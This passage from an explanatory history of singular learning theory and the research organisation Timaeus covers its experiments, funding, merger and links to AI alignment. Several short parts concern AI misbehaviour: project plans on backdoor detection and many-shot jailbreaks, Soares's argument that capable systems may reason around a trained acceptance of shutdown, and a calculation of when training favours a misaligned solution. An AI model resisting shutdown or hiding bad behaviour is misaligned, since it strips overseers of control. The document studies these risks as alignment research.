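At 90 degrees, where both solutions are exact, the posterior favored the one-node region, as the free energy formula predicts. The posterior had already switched to that region at θ = 1.26 radians, or about 72 degrees. The two true weight vectors were then still about 36 degrees apart, so the posterior favored a simpler solution that could not quite reproduce the function.

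Carroll explained the switch by counting parameters. Each node has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, and the network has one output bias. That makes nine parameters for two nodes and five for one. Watanabe had proved an upper bound on the free energy of ReLU networks in which half of this count plays the role of λ, which gives 4.5 and 2.5. If these are treated as the actual values of λ, the one-node solution's complexity term is lower by 2 log n, while its loss term is higher by n times its extra loss. It therefore has the lower free energy as long as the extra loss is below (2 log n)/n, or about 0.014 for 1,000 samples. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the extra loss falls to zero, so it must drop below that threshold at some point.

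The counts of nine and five include one free direction per node from rescaling. Removing these directions gives seven and four, so the saving is closer to 1.5 log n and the threshold for 1,000 samples is about 0.010. Carroll also did not estimate λ, because estimating it by sampling was too difficult at the time. His experiment confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't test the size of the predicted penalty.

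Two other features of the setup helped the one-node solution. The prior was a bell curve centered on zero, which Carroll acknowledged probably had some influence. The result held up under a flatter prior, but his sampler became unstable and returned some solutions with very high loss, so he did not pursue it. The regions also leave out many exact solutions. At 90 degrees the two nodes can split the total length of 2 in any proportion, such as 0.5 and 1.5, but Carroll's two-node region includes only nearly even splits. This may partly explain why he found almost no samples there.

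A second experiment used three nodes whose weight vectors sum to zero, so the original and reversed arrangements were both exact. The posterior put more probability on the original. When Carroll lengthened one of the true weight vectors, the reversed arrangement became less accurate, and by the time the vector had doubled in length, no samples had that arrangement. He classed this as a second-order transition because the reversed arrangement disappeared without ever having been the more probable of the two.

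Carroll suspected that the two arrangements had the same λ and differed only in finer details of their geometry. In the reversed arrangement, all three nodes have to cancel across the whole central region, and a small error in any of them spoils the cancellation. If he was right, the preference came from the smaller terms of the free energy formula rather than from λ. Toy settings remained common for such tests, and in December 2025 Lakkapragada (2025) still used them to study free energy and phase transitions in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

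### The titles

These posts were more cautious than their titles. Hoogland claimed in his title to explain why neural networks generalize, but he left open in the text whether the Bayesian results apply to networks that people actually train. In part 2, Carroll wrote "This is why neural networks can generalise well!" and added "...sort of" on the next line. He explained that SGD may not find the regions to which the posterior gives most weight. He postulated that SGD and the posterior are in some sense equivalent, and called proving this a key open problem.

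The gap between title and text came up in November 2023, when Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain generalization in neural networks. In the discussion under that post, Carroll replied that "basically nobody knew anything about SLT" when he wrote the sequence, so it made sense to attract attention first and explain the details later. He had considered saying that networks *can* obey Occam's razor, but thought this would obscure the main point. Linear regression can also produce simple models if the right coefficients happen to be zero, but its posterior does not concentrate on those models.

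Carroll's defense is reasonable for an obscure theory, and he did put his main caveat at the top of part 0. But it fits January better than June, when Hoogland's post was five months old and a two-week summit was about to start. The emphasis also misled people. Murfet said in the same discussion that he had met some, at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere, who believed the theory had somehow resolved the generalization puzzle. He agreed that the criticism of the messaging was fair, and thought the theory's value at that point was in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges in networks.

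### Readers' questions

Many comments on Carroll's posts were about what the theory adds to simpler ideas. Under part 0, one reader asked whether you could reach the same conclusions by counting how many settings of a network's bits produce each function. Another thought Carroll had made a strawman of classical theory, which does not always measure complexity by counting parameters. A third wanted the classical account and its failures set out in one place, and Carroll replied with a point-by-point comparison.

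The sharpest exchange, under part 2, began when a skeptical reader asked whether the theory could predict which activation functions, such as the ReLU, work well. Carroll answered that the field was too young for that but could predict certain phase transitions in small networks. The reader objected that Watanabe's "Bayes generalisation error" is not what people normally mean by generalization, and that nobody had shown that SGD reaches solutions with low λ. Carroll defended the term but agreed that the question about SGD was open.

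In a comment on part 4, a reader pointed out that language models often see each training example only once, so the number of training steps nearly matches the number of samples. The reader asked whether this might narrow the gap between SGD and the theory. Carroll broadly agreed and thought the idea was worth pursuing. Even in this case, SGD carries a single parameter setting forward, while a Bayesian learner reweights all of them. Murfet later explicitly distinguished transitions during SGD training from Bayesian transitions, and classed Carroll's example as Bayesian.

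The available figures measure votes rather than readership. On LessWrong, part 1 has 62 points, part 3 has 38, part 4 has 35, and part 2, which has the boldest title, has the fewest at 31. On the Alignment Forum, the sequence's index shows 29 votes for part 0, between 14 and 22 for each of the other parts, and no comments.

### Simpler introductions

Later writers tried to make the theory more approachable. *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula* is a proof sketch by a learner, who wrote it mostly for personal use and compared its rigor to that of a lecture in experimental physics.

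Järviniemi (2024) wrote *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* for non-experts. The post is a conversation between Alice, who has looked at the existing materials and still has "basically no idea what's going on", and Bob, who reluctantly explains. It has 119 points on LessWrong, nearly twice as many as part 1 of Carroll's sequence.

Järviniemi also chose a different starting point. Bob first introduces the theory as a way to study how a model develops during training, as one might study people by following them through childhood and puberty. He then describes the Bayesian approach and says it is feasible for a network with 7 parameters but not for one with 7 billion. Bob winks instead of answering when Alice asks whether the results will apply to real models trained by gradient descent.

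Hoogland's own emphasis moved toward safety. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers needed a science to make safe, and presented the theory as a way to connect training data to the structure inside models. However, a published summary of it still opens with the older claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalize.

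## How did a summit and a few grants produce a research organisation?

In June 2023, while Carroll's posts were coming out, Hoogland, Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden ran the two-week Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, where alignment researchers could hear the theory explained live. Van Wingerden was a physicist who had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. The same month, the four began planning the organization that became Timaeus.

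### Two weeks in June

The organizers first advertised a single two-week seminar in Berkeley, then split it into an online part, from 19 to 23 June, and an in-person part at the Rose Garden Inn, from 24 June to 2 July. Two days before the start, Lin (2023) wrote in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* that the summit would end on 1 July and that the second week would be held at both the Rose Garden Inn and a venue called Atlantis, at 2401 Piedmont Avenue. The organizers had offered accommodation for that week, so perhaps people slept at the inn, met at Atlantis and went home on 2 July. The lecturers for the online week spoke at the Topos Institute, which streamed their talks.

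About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to a funding proposal that the organizers later posted on Manifund. They aimed the first week at anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. Its lectures covered thermodynamics, algebraic geometry, Watanabe's results and catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes in smoothly varying systems. The week also included introductions to alignment and to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. The advertised speakers included Murfet, Wei, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland.

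Some of the lectures were demanding. Leon Lang wrote a note about a single slide, number 14 in "SLT low 4", to explain to himself how zeta functions enter the derivation of the free energy formula. Lang advised others to watch the video instead.

For the second week, the organizers planned to apply the theory to the toy model of superposition, a small network built to study how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. They also scheduled research talks, open discussion and a weekend hackathon to build new tools. They hoped that alignment researchers would learn the theory and start joint projects with people who already knew it.

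The organizers presented the theory as a route to new interpretability tools, especially for detecting phase transitions during training. Lin called it a promising approach to alignment. He thought that significant progress on alignment would probably need radical breakthroughs in understanding what AI systems know and how that knowledge forms, but he wrote that this understanding would not solve alignment on its own.

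Filan decided to attend the summit after hearing several people mention the theory, including Quintin Pope, a guest on his podcast, AXRP. He told listeners that he is the man asking "kind of basic questions" in the recordings. In his later interview with Hoogland, Filan said he had found the event pretty fun, even though he went only to the lectures and missed "the fun bit". It seemed to him that at some point in 2023 everyone around him was talking about singular learning theory.

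Joar Skalse left the workshop unconvinced by the theory. When he published his criticism on 19 November, he said he had been meaning to write it since the workshop, almost six months earlier.

The summit produced more than 30 hours of recorded lectures, and the organizers promised about 200 pages of notes. It also led to the developmental interpretability agenda, a plan to understand networks by studying how their structure forms during training. The organizers published the agenda soon afterwards.

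### The first grants

The organizers now had an agenda but no money to pursue it. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the obvious funders, was short of money too. Its grants report, *April 2023* (2023), lists reserves of $992,870 on 3 July, about what the fund had been spending each month that spring. The fund had received about 45% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, and was trying to become more independent of it.

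The four organizers sought funding on Manifund, a website where people post projects that need money. Manifund gives some donors, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they choose. The organizers proposed a six-month project and said they should know by the end whether developmental interpretability was viable. They planned to look for phase transitions in several kinds of network, starting with the toy model of superposition, and write papers on the results.

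In their proposal, the organizers said they expected developmental interpretability to become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years if the project succeeded. They also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years, and wrote that the agenda and its impact "would not exist without us".

Like other applicants, they had to explain how their project could do harm. They answered that a better understanding of neural networks might help people build more powerful ones. They declined to describe how, but thought the risk was quite low for the next year and were less confident about the longer term. Part of the money would pay for a fellowship to assess the risk.

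The project had raised $112,000 when Manifund first reported the grant, and Timaeus gave the total as $142,000 in October. A later review gives the initial budget as $145,000. The main donors were Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Weinberg was excited enough to offer to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted.

Hubinger had supervised Hoogland at MATS, and Kidd was its co-director. Hubinger also became an adviser to Timaeus. So some of the first money came from people who already had ties to the team, which makes the grant weaker evidence that outsiders found the mathematics convincing. Such ties are common in a small field, and donors who have them may well be better informed than strangers.

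Lightspeed Grants supported Carroll directly. According to his biography at the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit in Sydney, he used the grant to research developmental interpretability independently. During that time he co-authored papers on how small models develop and wrote posts explaining the field. The four organizers had also applied to Lightspeed and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund with broader versions of their Manifund proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported Timaeus, but Timaeus's 2024 list of funders does not include Lightspeed.

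### The founding of Timaeus

Timaeus announced its existence on LessWrong on 22 October 2023, according to Gietelink Oldenziel's list of posts. The name comes from a dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. The founders pointed out that Plato was wrong about the solids, but they liked his idea that mathematics could explain nature.

They aimed to make fundamental breakthroughs in alignment using ideas from mathematics and the sciences. They planned to start with singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, then broaden their research. One long-term goal was to develop "understanding-based evals", tests that examine both a model's behavior and how the model arrives at it.

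Hoogland became executive director. Van Wingerden, who, like Hoogland, had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach.

Murfet's position was less clear. The Manifund proposal had included him in the core team. Timaeus listed him as research director in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, but in the LessWrong version it left him off the team and credited him with establishing the research agenda. By February 2024, Timaeus was describing his Melbourne group as a close collaborator. He left the university to join Timaeus a year later.

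The first hires were two research assistants, Sai Niranjan and George Wang. The team worked remotely, mostly through online seminars and a Discord server. Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor, received the grants on behalf of the new organisation. The founders said they could use another $500,000 immediately and would try to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well.

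They also wanted to bring established scientists into alignment. They thought AI safety had too few senior researchers and mentors, and that a subject with real mathematics could attract some from universities. They planned to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, modeled on the mathematical methods courses that physics students take. The organization's review of 2024 does not mention the course.

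The founders acknowledged that this outreach might speed up AI capabilities, because scientists who learn about alignment may end up working on something else. They argued that scientists were becoming interested anyway, and that the open question was when they would start contributing and what they would work on. A LessWrong reader asked whether Timaeus might keep results private by default, in case interpretability made AI systems more powerful before anyone could control them. The team answered that it did not publish by default and would decide project by project.

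Another reader asked what the group needed besides money. A University of Melbourne academic, evidently Murfet, replied that he had plenty of experience supervising students and running a research group, but that "scientific institution building is a next-level problem". He asked to meet people who had done it.

### Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford

The founders began organising further meetings before they announced Timaeus. In September 2023 they held a four-day workshop on the theory with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam. In early October they ran a two-day hackathon in Melbourne with two local groups, AI Safety Melbourne and Responsible AI Development. The hackathon led to at least one piece of research, a LessWrong post by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob on the learning coefficient of networks trained on modular addition.

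In November the founders held a seven-day conference in Oxford, with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Some senior researchers stayed two more days for an introduction to long-term open problems. This was the academic outreach that the founders had promised in October.

In February 2024, Timaeus reported that it had grown to six people in its first four months: the three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. Members had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the team had released a software package for estimating learning coefficients. Timaeus wrote that it was substantially more confident in its research agenda.

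Timaeus listed four papers in support of this, but the first two were mostly or entirely finished before the October launch. Those two are better evidence of what Murfet's group and its collaborators could do than of what the new organisation had added.

Timaeus had enough money to last until October 2024. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent researchers if this continued. It also lacked senior researchers who could lead projects, a shortage it had hoped to relieve across the whole field.

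A later conference, ILIAD, in 2024, covered singular learning theory alongside other theoretical approaches to AI safety, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Its organizers announced a successor, ODYSSEY, in April 2025. Timaeus helped organize the first Australian AI Safety Forum, planned for November 2024, with the Gradient Institute and organizations affiliated with the University of Sydney.

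By late 2024, Hoogland was describing a split in which Murfet and his students concentrated on theory while Timaeus applied it to larger models. Much of his outreach was giving talks and looking for questions in other people's research that the theory might answer. He hoped eventually to give AI companies and policymakers working techniques.

### The second request to Manifund

Timaeus raised $800,000 between October 2023 and mid-2024. The money came from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and it would last until 1 January 2025. Timaeus asked for another $670,000 in a new Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, to extend its runway from six months to about a year.

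The proposal described the first project as a success and said it was time to apply the results to practical safety problems. About three quarters of the new money, $500,000, would pay for researchers and other staff, and $55,000 would pay for computing. The Gradient Institute would partner on some of the projects and share their cost.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR.AI, explained his support in the comments. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team and produced research. He also thought Timaeus deserved some credit for popularizing the study of how networks change during training, which the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, had taken up.

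But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth, and he said he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach would work. He was somewhat skeptical of this kind of theory because he had seen others, such as the neural tangent kernel (a mathematical approximation of neural networks), turn out to explain little about real networks. If the approach failed, he expected Timaeus to recognize this eventually and move to something more useful.

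Gleave also disclosed two small conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally about once a month, and Hoogland worked in a shared office run by FAR.AI, which might earn a little more rent if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund, which accepts such conflicts as long as donors disclose them. Chen added that Timaeus had been among the projects that most excited Manifund's regrantors the year before.

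Gleave was unusually candid about the uncertainty behind the funding. He could see that the team worked hard and well, but he could not tell whether the theory was right.

The donors gave $80,680, about 12% of what Timaeus had asked for. In August 2026 Hoogland reported the outcomes of the four main projects.

| Project proposed in 2024 | Outcome by August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A safety test based on how a model computes its answers | Turned into a project called "singular psychometrics", which the team never published. Some of its ideas went into a later paper on compressing models. |
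| Detecting backdoors, hidden behaviors that certain inputs set off | Timaeus built no detector. Someone else later succeeded with a closely related method. |
| Explaining why training can hide a bad behavior instead of removing it | Led to a position paper and to continuing work on biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. |
| Studying jailbreaks that use many examples in one prompt | Not done, though the team studied related questions in another project. |

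After the grant fell short, Timaeus had prioritized singular psychometrics, a project to tell whether a model had memorized a benchmark or could really do the task. In early 2025 it expected to finish the work by the end of March. Hoogland later explained that other researchers had independently developed some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable.

These results were modest compared with the proposal. Hoogland attributed this to the funding shortfall and to priorities that changed during the research. Both explanations are plausible, since the donors had funded less than an eighth of the plan.

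### Open Philanthropy and the growth of 2025

Timaeus got most of its next budget from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025. The grants were for operating expenses, so Timaeus did not have to tie the money to particular projects.

The stated reason was that Timaeus wanted to understand how training data and model design determine the way a model generalizes, which could lead to valuable applications in alignment. The notice doesn't discuss how likely such applications were.

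The following month, Timaeus said it had grown from four people to eight since its founding, would soon have up to twelve, and had about $2.5 million for 2025. If it counted both Open Philanthropy grants towards that year, they made up about 62% of the total. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had become a partner. Besides singular psychometrics, the two organisations were studying how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal them.

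Timaeus wrote in a hiring notice for jobs starting in spring 2025 that it planned to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months. By January 2026, it had hubs in both cities and in Melbourne, and was recruiting engineers and scientists at $50 to $100 an hour to run experiments on language models with tens of billions of parameters.

Timaeus was still not financially secure. Its new jobs were contract positions that depended on grants lasting six months to a year, and it could not promise longer employment until it had confirmed more funding.

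### The merger into Resolution

In 2026 Timaeus joined with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to form a much larger nonprofit. They launched it as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. The founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus, but not Gietelink Oldenziel. Research directors will run their own groups and report to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

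The founders of Resolution want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They intend to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment at once and to use AI systems to speed up the work. They acknowledge that every one of these approaches could fail. They also worry that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for younger ones, whom they do not plan to train.

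Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is more than a thousand times the size of the first Manifund grant. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution hopes to add others.

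Only part of the money is for singular learning theory, which falls within one of the five research areas the founders listed as interests. Other researchers have joined with their own work. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* explains that the team's members hope AI will speed up their research, but do not want their joining to be seen as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. One of them had worried that automating alignment research might also make AI systems more capable.

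Hoogland confirmed in his August 2026 report to Manifund donors that Timaeus had merged into Resolution. He now describes himself as a cofounder of Resolution and a former executive director of Timaeus (Hoogland, 2026). The founders expect singular learning theory to help them understand how networks learn and generalize, but not to give the full picture. They wrote that it might show when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for. For that, they look to scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

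## What did developmental interpretability propose?

Mechanistic interpretability usually starts from a finished network and looks for features (the things the network represents) and circuits (the groups of weights that compute with them). In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed dividing this work over the course of training, explaining each new piece of structure when it appears.

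### The argument in steps

The steps of their argument had very different standing in July 2023:

1. Much of a network's structure forms in sudden changes during training. This was a working hypothesis. The authors cited five papers in support, including one on how DeepMind's AlphaZero acquired its knowledge of chess.
2. A Bayesian learner can go through phase transitions as it sees more data. To leading order, this follows from the free energy formula, a theorem.
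3. Most of the sudden changes that researchers see in training are transitions of this Bayesian kind. The authors called this a conjecture.
4. Singular learning theory has quantities that should change at a transition. One is the learning coefficient. Another is the singular fluctuation, which depends on how much the losses on individual samples vary across the posterior. Both come from Watanabe's theorems, but their use as detectors in training rested on an analogy with physics.
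5. Researchers can measure these quantities while a network trains. The authors had preliminary evidence for this from one toy model.
6. Researchers can interpret each transition separately and combine the results into an account of the whole network. This was a hope, based on an analogy with developmental biology.
7. They can then notice a dangerous structure as it forms, and prevent it or stop the training. The authors described this as the ideal scenario.

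Only the claim about the posterior was based on a theorem. Murfet later told AXRP that even this claim was uncertain, because nobody knew the smaller terms of the formula well enough to be sure that the predicted jumps would occur, even in toy models.

The conjecture about training was much more speculative. The authors admitted that a single training run is like a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. But they argued that both kinds of transition have a common cause in the geometry of the loss. A common cause makes some relation between them plausible, but two processes can still move through the same loss landscape differently.

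Hoogland and colleagues also argued that phase transitions are easy to find and likely to be universal. Both claims fit second-order transitions in physics, where some measurable quantities diverge and very different materials can behave alike. But when one region of parameter space takes over from another, as with A and B in the earlier example, the transition is first-order, as Hoogland described it in 2025. First-order transitions need not show either feature, so these two arguments cover only some of the transitions the theory predicts.

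### Two motivating examples

The first example came from a 2022 paper on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier tokens. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, the head makes "Potter" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one stores with each token a record of the token before it, and the later one finds a token whose record matches the current token.

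Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within a short window early in training. In the same window, the model gets much better at in-context learning and a small bump appears in its loss curve. The developmental interpretability agenda needed more examples like this, in which a circuit, an ability and a visible change in training appear together.

The second example was the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published in 2022. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h and then tries to reconstruct the features:

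h = Wx, reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With five features and two numbers in h, each feature becomes a direction in a plane. If features rarely occur together, the network can store all five with little interference by arranging them as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw such arrangements change suddenly during training. The model is small enough to analyze exactly, and Hoogland and colleagues said they had already checked by hand how its training transitions relate to Bayesian ones.

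Nobody had shown that the formation of induction heads in real language models was a transition in Watanabe's sense. The toy model could be analyzed exactly, but it did not process language or have goals. The first experiments therefore had to connect the mathematics of the toy model to language models.

### The analogy with embryos

Developmental biologists explain an adult animal through the key steps by which it grew from an embryo. Individual mice differ, but their organs fit together in the same way, and biology depends on that regularity. Interpretability needs a similar regularity across neural networks. If two networks trained on similar data develop quite different internal structures, researchers have to start again with each one.

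The authors acknowledged the influence of the mathematician René Thom, whose book *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* they called inspiring but controversial. They also drew on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and computer science in which a program can be read as a record of how someone built it, rule by rule, from basic pieces. They hoped to read the history of a network's transitions in a similar way. That history would give the form of the network's "program", and knowledge that was more perceptual and less universal across networks would supply the content.

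In a 2025 talk, Hoogland illustrated the analogy with a map of a zebrafish embryo, in which cell lineages branch repeatedly into specialized types. He said there are logarithmically fewer transitions than end states, so studying the transitions saves a lot of work. This is true of one cell type's history but not of the whole animal. If every branching splits a lineage in two, an animal with 1,024 cell types has 1,023 branchings, although each type has passed through only about ten. The approach could therefore save a lot of work for someone tracing one worrying structure, but much less for someone trying to explain the entire network.

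The proponents of developmental interpretability noted that studying networks during training was not new. Naomi Saphra had already urged interpretability researchers to repeat their analyses on copies of a model saved at different points in training. When a reader mentioned this, Hoogland replied that the main difference was developmental interpretability's emphasis on phase transitions as singular learning theory describes them.

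### How the agenda could fail

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which they could turn out to be wrong:

- Transitions are too infrequent. A few large structures, such as induction heads, form suddenly, but almost everything else builds up gradually.
- They are too frequent. Some of the weights go through transitions almost constantly, and nobody can tell which ones matter.
- They are too large. Each transition involves most of the network, so explaining one is as hard as explaining the whole.
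- They are too isolated. Researchers can explain individual structures but cannot combine them into an account of the final model.

The authors thought they had substantial evidence against the third. Networks can perform very well even when training is restricted to changing their weights within a space of very few dimensions, and classifiers with k categories tend to learn in a slowly changing space of k dimensions. But a single direction in that space can involve every weight in the network, so a change confined to a few dimensions may not be confined to one identifiable part. The success of pruning, in which engineers delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance, is more relevant evidence.

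The list has no thresholds, such as the share of structure that would have to form suddenly for the agenda to succeed. It also omits two possible failures. The conjecture about training, which the authors elsewhere treated as an open question, could be false, or the method could find and explain transitions without revealing which ones are dangerous.

The plan for the first six months was to run basic checks on a range of networks with known structure. In each network, the researchers would detect the transitions, save copies of the network around them, sort the weights by their role in each transition, and compare the results with the structure of the finished network.

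### Wentworth, Samin and Kosoy

Wentworth thought the case for developmental interpretability was stronger than its proponents had made it, and he offered what he called a hand-wavy version of the stronger argument. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so outside observers can see where its behavior is heading and have time to react. At a transition, it changes suddenly and extrapolation fails, so transitions are the moments safety researchers most need to detect.

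This argument would still hold even if most structure turned out to form gradually, because the few sudden changes would still be the hardest to anticipate. However, it assumes that outside observers can tell when a network is between transitions. Murfet told AXRP that this may be difficult in a large model, which learns many things at once. While one structure is about to change, another part of the network may be steadily memorizing the names of US presidents, so the overall loss keeps falling smoothly. He guessed that most transitions in large models affect only some of the weights and some of the data. If so, Wentworth's argument is a reason to measure the inside of the network, because a smoothly falling loss is not good evidence that nothing sudden is happening.

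Another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could detect a transition in advance. Murfet replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators. In the group's limited experience, mostly with the toy model, the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition earlier. He did not know whether it would be early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. He guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition. That would be enough for interpretation, but preventing a structure from forming may require earlier warning.

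Kosoy reviewed the post around the end of 2024 for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. She called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas. In her view, it was among the few that tried to understand deep learning "head on" with a powerful mathematical tool, and it balanced theory with experiment. She thought it might eventually connect theoretical research, including her own program, with empirical research.

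Her first reservation was about the focus on phase transitions. She thought singular learning theory might explain generalization whether or not transitions are important, and that generalization should be the main focus. Alignment methods have to generalize correctly from limited data, so researchers need to know which conditions guarantee this, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. A universal theory of generalization might also help to infer human values. People's behavior comes from their values through a learning process. If that process generalizes as other learning does, researchers might be able to work backwards from behavior to values, or at least define "human values" precisely enough to study.

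Kosoy's second reservation was that the theory lacked two pieces:

- It describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is too expensive to compute, instead of SGD. She suggested extending it to SGD or to another practical algorithm, perhaps one that samples parameters at random and gradually approaches the posterior. Some geometric quantity might determine how long this takes, just as the learning coefficient determines how much data a learner needs.
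- It does not explain what is special about neural networks among all singular models. Perhaps some universal property makes transformers about as good as a learning machine can be. Or perhaps the learning coefficients of particular network designs match some other measure of simplicity that philosophers have independent reasons to accept.

She wrote that if researchers found both pieces, singular learning theory would become the theory of deep learning and perhaps of learning in general. She called her reservations minor, but the missing pieces are large, because without them the theory explains little about why networks trained in practice behave as they do. As of September 2025, neither she nor Wentworth had received a reply under the post.

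### Murfet's case from training data

In his 2024 interview with AXRP, Murfet gave a broader reason to connect the theory to alignment. Networks of different sizes, and from different training runs, often learn similar internal representations. These networks mainly have their data in common, so he inferred that structure in the data largely determines structure in the network.

Many alignment methods also work through data. Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good behavior, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it on people's judgments of its answers. Murfet argued that anyone relying on such methods has to know which patterns in the data a model learns most deeply.

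Some patterns explain much more than others. The rules of arithmetic, for instance, fit countless scenes involving apples, coins or people. Murfet suspected that reasoning and planning are similarly deep patterns, while the behaviors that developers add by fine-tuning are shallower. In situations unlike the training data, the shallower patterns may break first, leaving the model with its abilities but without its good behavior.

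Murfet presented this as his own version of an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work well far outside their training, but that their alignment will not carry over along with their capabilities. He called this the "sharp left turn". He argued that a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as the laws of arithmetic underlie facts about bags of apples. In his view, no comparable structure moves the system's goals toward what people want.

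Soares's main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more surviving children, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than the goal of reproducing. Once people could reason well enough to pursue that goal deliberately, they invented condoms. Murfet thought critics had focused too much on this comparison and missed the more general point about patterns in data.

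Murfet's version of Soares's argument leaves out Soares's expectation that capable systems would also have reasons to resist their training. A system that pursues almost any goal has an incentive to avoid shutdown, so it may override a trained habit of accepting shutdown. Measuring how deeply training has embedded that habit in the network would help with the problem Murfet described, but it might not show whether the system will later reason its way around the habit.

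Other writers hold the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them. It mostly favors the pessimistic view.

Murfet's best theoretical evidence came from deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no nonlinear functions, such as the ReLU, between them. These networks tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first and weaker ones later. This supports the idea of a hierarchy, but it does not show that a network keeps the patterns it learned early when the data change.

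Filan said it wasn't obvious how singular learning theory would help with any of this. Murfet answered that researchers would first have to learn how patterns in data become circuits. They would then need new quantities, beyond the learning coefficient, to measure how well each circuit withstands changes in the data. He thought the theory could eventually provide them. He called this account a motivating story, "but not one that has a lot of support right now", and said it was hard to tell exactly how it would help with alignment.

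### Could the work speed up AI capabilities?

Samin had also asked in 2023 whether predicting transitions would help people build more capable AI. Murfet did not answer that part of the question in his reply, but he talked about it at length with Filan the following year. He had discussed the question with colleagues at Timaeus and researchers at MIRI, among others, and remained very uncertain. A theoretical advance can suddenly explain many things, so he thought his answer might look extremely foolish within six months.

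Murfet's answer depended on what limits progress in AI. If companies can reach dangerous levels of capability without any deep new insight, a better theory adds little risk. If they get stuck for lack of insight, a theory of how data shape networks might help them design better networks. He thought the evidence so far fit the first case, since progress in capabilities had needed essentially no theory. He suspected that alignment was a different kind of problem and might need theory.

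He therefore favored going ahead, while prioritizing work that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years. He would reconsider if progress in AI stalled and theory looked likely to restart it. He admitted that he had no systematic way to make these judgments.

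### The program in 2025

By 2025 training data had become the center of the program. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, turned Murfet's concern into a calculation. They considered an accurate but complex intended solution and a simpler, slightly less accurate misaligned one, which compete as regions B and A did in the earlier example:

log posterior odds of the misaligned solution ≈ Δλ · log n − ΔL · n

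Here Δλ is how much lower the misaligned solution's learning coefficient is, and ΔL is how much higher its loss is. Suppose that Δλ is 50 and that the two solutions differ in loss on only one training example in 10,000, where the misaligned one has an extra loss of 3. Then ΔL is 0.0003, and the posterior favors the misaligned solution until n reaches about 2.45 million. By then the data include about 245 examples on which it has the higher loss. If the two solutions have the same loss on every training example, ΔL is zero and more data only shift the posterior further toward the misaligned one.

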